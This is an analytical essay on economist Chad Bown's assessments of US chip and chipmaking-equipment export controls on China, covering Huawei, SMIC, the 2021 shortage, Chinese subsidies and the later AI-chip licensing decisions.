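China had promised to buy more American chips and chipmaking equipment anyway, under the Phase One trade agreement that took effect in February 2020. The agreement committed China to buying an additional $200 billion of American goods and services over 2020 and 2021, but the two governments published no target for chips or chipmaking equipment. Bown found that through October 2020 China's purchases of both were higher, in relative terms, than its purchases of the other products in the deal.

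Bown thought stockpiling explained this better than any effort to keep the agreement. He had no direct evidence of what the buyers intended, but the timing fits. In September newspapers reported that the US government might put SMIC, China's main foundry, on the Entity List, and in December it did. Companies such as SMIC had stepped up their equipment purchases, and China became the world's largest market for chipmaking equipment that year, according to Caixin Global's *China Stockpiles Chips and Chipmaking Machines to Resist US* (2021). Some of the extra chips may have gone into laptops and other electronics, since demand for these soared during the pandemic.

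Buying chips early could only delay the effect of a ban, because the stock would run out. But chipmaking machines can work for years, so buying them early gave Chinese factories equipment they could keep using afterwards.

The Phase One agreement and the export controls also contradicted each other. One part of the Trump administration wanted China to buy more American chips and equipment, while another restricted their sale to Huawei and SMIC, two of the most obvious customers. Bown thought this could not last. For a few months, though, the threat of a ban probably raised American sales more than the agreement did.

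Bown returned to Phase One in a June 2026 interview with The Wire China, *Soumaya Keynes and Chad Bown on Fighting and Winning Trade Wars*. He pointed out that China had kept its retaliatory tariffs, so its government would have had to tell companies to buy American goods despite the extra cost. China had left integrated circuits and chipmaking equipment off its tariff list, so this problem hardly arose for chips, and the main obstacle to those sales was American policy.

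### Who caused the 2021 chip shortage?

By May 2021 buyers were waiting 18 weeks for chips, four weeks longer than at the previous peak, and car factories were standing idle. In July Bown called the change in US trade policy "one of the biggest culprits" in the shortage. He blamed the 25% tariff the United States put on Chinese chips in 2018 and fears of tighter export controls, which led Chinese buyers to hoard chips. By 2020 the United States was buying half as many chips from China as before and had not made up the difference elsewhere.

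He also listed causes unrelated to trade policy. Carmakers had cancelled orders early in the pandemic and then found the chip factories busy with orders for home-office equipment. A winter storm in Texas, a drought in Taiwan, and an earthquake and a fire in Japan slowed production.

Three years later, Bown and Wang listed similar causes with a different emphasis. They wrote that pandemic disruptions had clearly caused much of the shortage, and that tariffs and hoarding accounted for some of the US shortage.

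Bown did not estimate in either article how much each cause contributed, but the later wording fits his own explanation better. An American tariff discourages American buyers and leaves the chips for buyers elsewhere, so it can explain a shortage in the United States more easily than a worldwide one. Hoarding takes chips away from buyers everywhere, but many of the missing chips were older types used in cars and kitchen appliances, and Bown did not show that Chinese companies were hoarding those types.

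### What the controls added to China's plans

In May 2020, Bown wrote that the fear of losing American technology might lead Beijing to increase its already considerable support for Chinese chipmakers. By July 2021, he was stating as fact that China had thrown "even more money" at them, though he gave no figures.

The Chinese government wanted its own chip industry long before it had to worry about Huawei's supplies, which weakens this claim. It published a national plan for the industry in 2014 and set up an investment fund, the Big Fund, which has since raised tens of billions of dollars. In 2015 its Made in China 2025 policy set market-share targets for Chinese chip companies at home and abroad. Bown and Wang cite an OECD study which found that from 2014 to 2018, before Huawei's listing, government support for SMIC and another large company, Tsinghua Unigroup, exceeded 30% of their annual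 revenue.

China added new support afterwards, announcing in 2020 that advanced chip factories would pay no corporate income tax for ten years. Bown and Wang also cite $1.75 billion in subsidies to 190 listed companies in 2022, but without a comparable figure for 2018, this doesn't show whether subsidies increased.

Bown now regards the subsidies as a fixed feature of China's economy. IELP Blog's *Trade War Games (Review of How To Win a Trade War)* (2026) quotes a May 2026 *New York Times* article in which he and Keynes wrote that Beijing had no intention of giving up its "subsidy-soaked economic model". If that is right, the subsidies would have continued without the controls, and the controls could at most have made them larger or more urgent.

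The controls had a clearer effect on demand. Phone makers had little use for subsidised Chinese chips while they could buy better ones abroad, but the Chinese chips became worth considering once foreign ones were unavailable or might become so. Bown and Wang compared this to the US–Japan chip agreement of 1986, which made room for new competitors by limiting Japanese exports and steadying prices. South Korea's share of American chip imports rose from 6% in 1987 to 16% in 1999.

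Bown gave the best evidence for this effect in a June 2026 interview on EconoFact's podcast, *How to Win a Trade War*. The research company TechInsights takes smartphones apart to see whose components are inside. Huawei's phones, Bown said, now contain basically Chinese chips. Phones from Oppo and Vivo, two Chinese competitors that can still buy abroad, contain mainly Western technology, even though the Chinese government has pleaded with companies to use domestic chips.

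All three companies operate under the same industrial policy, but only Huawei has lost its foreign suppliers. This suggests that the controls, much more than the government's plans, made Huawei switch. The effect also seems not to have spread far, since Huawei's competitors have not switched. Bown called this evidence anecdotal, and Huawei was unusual in having its own chip designer, HiSilicon, before the controls began.

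Bown and Wang judged in 2024 that China's record was "decidedly mixed". They found that Chinese companies led in no part of the supply chain. The companies were competitive in packaging, which adds little value, and played some part in chip design and memory chips. They also made older kinds of chips in large volumes. SMIC was several years behind TSMC in advanced logic chips, and Chinese suppliers of chipmaking equipment and design software were weak.

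Bown and Wang offered several explanations. China started decades after its competitors in an industry that favours established companies, and its chipmakers were small and short of experienced staff. Bown and Wang listed export controls last and said only that these "may hobble" China's progress. The mixed record doesn't show whether the controls held the industry back or helped it by creating extra demand.

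### From Huawei's suppliers to China's factories

Until December 2020, the US government had used American machines to influence what foreign factories sold to Huawei. The SMIC listing that month extended the controls by requiring suppliers to get a licence to sell such machines to SMIC, whether or not SMIC was working for Huawei.

In October 2022 the Biden administration extended this approach to China's advanced chip factories in general. It restricted exports of the most sophisticated chips and of advanced chipmaking equipment, but left alone factories that made older chips. Bown and Wang argued that the Huawei case had prepared the way, because officials had learned from the 2020 rule how much foreign factories depended on American machines, and two years later they used the same dependence to limit what China could manufacture for itself. Bown and Wang did not quote any official who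 described the decision this way, but their account is plausible because the SMIC listing came between the two measures.

The US government tightened these controls in 2023, partly because Nvidia and Intel had designed chips for China that stayed just within the limits. Bown and Wang thought another reason might have been the news that SMIC had made advanced chips despite being on the Entity List.

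China also retaliated. In May 2023 it barred companies that work on key infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron, which left more of the market to South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Bown and Wang saw this as a way to divide South Korea from the United States. After the Netherlands announced its equipment controls that June, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two materials that chipmakers need. It had produced 98% of the world's gallium in 2022. These measures fit Bown's 2021 forecast that controls shared among allies would make China more confrontational.

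### Huawei's phone and AI chips

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced main chip made by SMIC. The United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC three years earlier, and SMIC had been on the Entity List for most of that time. The phone showed that the controls had not stopped Huawei from obtaining advanced chips, but it did not show how many SMIC could make or at what cost. SMIC may have relied on foreign machines it bought before the restrictions, in which case the stockpiling of 2020 helped make the chip possible.

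Huawei's Ascend chips, which train and run AI models, are a harder test than its phones. A phone maker can sell a phone that is a little slower than its competitors', but AI developers need enormous numbers of chips and gain directly from faster ones.

By this measure Huawei is well behind. Feith (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee in June that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He credited the controls with much of the gap. However, Feith was arguing for stricter controls, and the gap could also widen because Nvidia is improving quickly, so the figures alone don't establish why Huawei is not catching up.

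Huawei's chip output is also a problem. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, probably 2026. It describes Chinese manufacturers as dependent on older tools and a very inefficient process because they still cannot replace foreign suppliers of advanced lithography machines. This is more direct evidence that the equipment controls matter, since it identifies the step that holds up production.

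Huawei's chips are nevertheless in use. In April 2026 the company said that the latest model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, could run on them. Alan Estevez, who helped run the export controls as head of BIS under President Biden, defended them in The Wire China's interview *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. He said DeepSeek's use of Huawei's chips was mostly for inference, which means running a finished model, and that training a new one is different. He also said the Chinese themselves would still name high-end computing power as their biggest shortage.

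Kumar (2025) argued in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* that the controls had failed and had only pushed China to build its own AI industry. Chris McGuire, the former White House official who called in Congress for stronger controls, argues the opposite in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, saying that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia.

Separating the controls on chips from the controls on machines resolves much of this disagreement. Huawei's loss of TSMC helped Chinese manufacturing by giving SMIC a large customer that had nowhere else to go, but SMIC could not serve that customer well without access to the best machines. Kumar is right that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to replace American chips, but the figures from 2026 support McGuire on whether Huawei has been able to do so at the leading edge. Both sets of controls have probably hurt Huawei,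 because without them TSMC could have gone on making its chips.

Bown and Wang had also described how China could succeed without catching up. If demand shifted from the advanced chips in phones and data servers to simpler ones for electric cars and household electronics, Chinese companies could win on volume. The AI boom has since raised demand for the most advanced chips, so the shift has not happened in the form they imagined. But Bown told The Wire China in 2026 that China might still dominate older kinds of chips. He pointed to Nexperia, a Dutch-based, Chinese-owned company that makes simple chips for cars. In 2025 an interruption to its supplies nearly shut down carmakers around the world.

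### Selling chips but not tools

In December 2020, Bown also drew on the difference between chips and machines when he raised the alternative of selling China most chips but not the tools for making them. Chinese companies would then have had less reason to buy from SMIC.

American policy has since moved some way in this direction, though not steadily:

- **April 2025:** The US government blocked sales of the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for China, as Feith recounts.
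- **August 2025:** It reversed the ban on the H20 and on a comparable chip from AMD, the MI308, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025).
- **January 2026:** BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China chips of the class of Nvidia's more powerful H200, and began to judge applications case by case, as Monexus (2026) reported.

Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell, remained off limits. This roughly matches Bown's alternative, in which China may buy good chips but not the best ones. It is hard to say which group the H200 belongs in. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing called it six times better than the best chip then available to China, and said China had no plans to match it for two years. In 2020 Bown was thinking mainly of an industry that sold chips for phones and network equipment. If the danger lies in what China can do with AI,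 selling it a chip far better than its own creates that danger directly, however dependent China remains on the seller.

The equipment controls, the other half of the alternative, are incomplete. The White House called for stronger controls in July 2025, including on important machine parts, but Feith told the Senate eleven months later that this had not yet happened. Selling more chips without closing the gaps in the equipment controls reduces the pressure on China and provides only part of the protection Bown had in mind.

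Bown's evidence about Oppo and Vivo supports the idea that Chinese companies will keep buying foreign chips if they can. But Beijing can interfere by telling them to buy Chinese ones. According to Reed (2026), in *The Geopolitical Reading List*, Bown and Keynes repeatedly warn in their book that a government can decide how to use an economic weapon but not how its target will respond. The American reversals since April 2025 suggest that Washington would also struggle to keep a consistent line between permitted and forbidden chips.

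### Bown's views since 2025

In his interviews about the book, Bown has put most of the blame for the trade conflict on China. Speaking to the economist Paul Krugman, in *How to Win a Trade War*, he traced the conflict to Made in China 2025 and to Xi Jinping's later "dual circulation" strategy, under which other countries would depend on China's supply chains while China depended on no one else's. He told EconoFact that Xi presented this strategy in a 2020 speech. The speech came after Huawei's listing, so the controls may have encouraged the strategy, much as Bown had warned in May 2020, but he did not mention this possibility in the interviews.

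He has also become more willing to support restrictions. He told The Wire China that there was "absolutely justification" for fighting a trade war with China, and in the EconoFact interview he defended the American ban on internet-connected Chinese cars, which someone might disable remotely. This departs less from his criticism of the Huawei controls than it may seem, because a ban on the cars keeps a suspect product out of the country, as Britain did when it barred Huawei from its 5G network, whereas the export controls tried to stop Huawei from making the product at all.

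Bown's present opinion on chip exports is harder to establish. When The Wire China asked whether export controls on AI chips were a waste of time, Keynes answered and Bown did not add his own view. She said that Nvidia's argument for selling to China was powerful, because Chinese engineers who use its chips help to improve them, but that on balance she favoured the controls. Bown had discussed the subject in April with Dan Kim, a former chief economist of the US government's chip subsidy programme, in a podcast episode titled *America's semiconductor policy and the AI race with China* (Bown 2026). Kim now works at TechInsights, the company whose phone research Bown cited two months after the episode.

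Bown still wants the United States to work with its allies, as he did in 2021, but he is less hopeful that it will. Keynes doubts that Western governments can agree on a common policy towards China. Bown told The Wire China that she would probably win that argument, because it was "just really hard" to get so many countries to act together.
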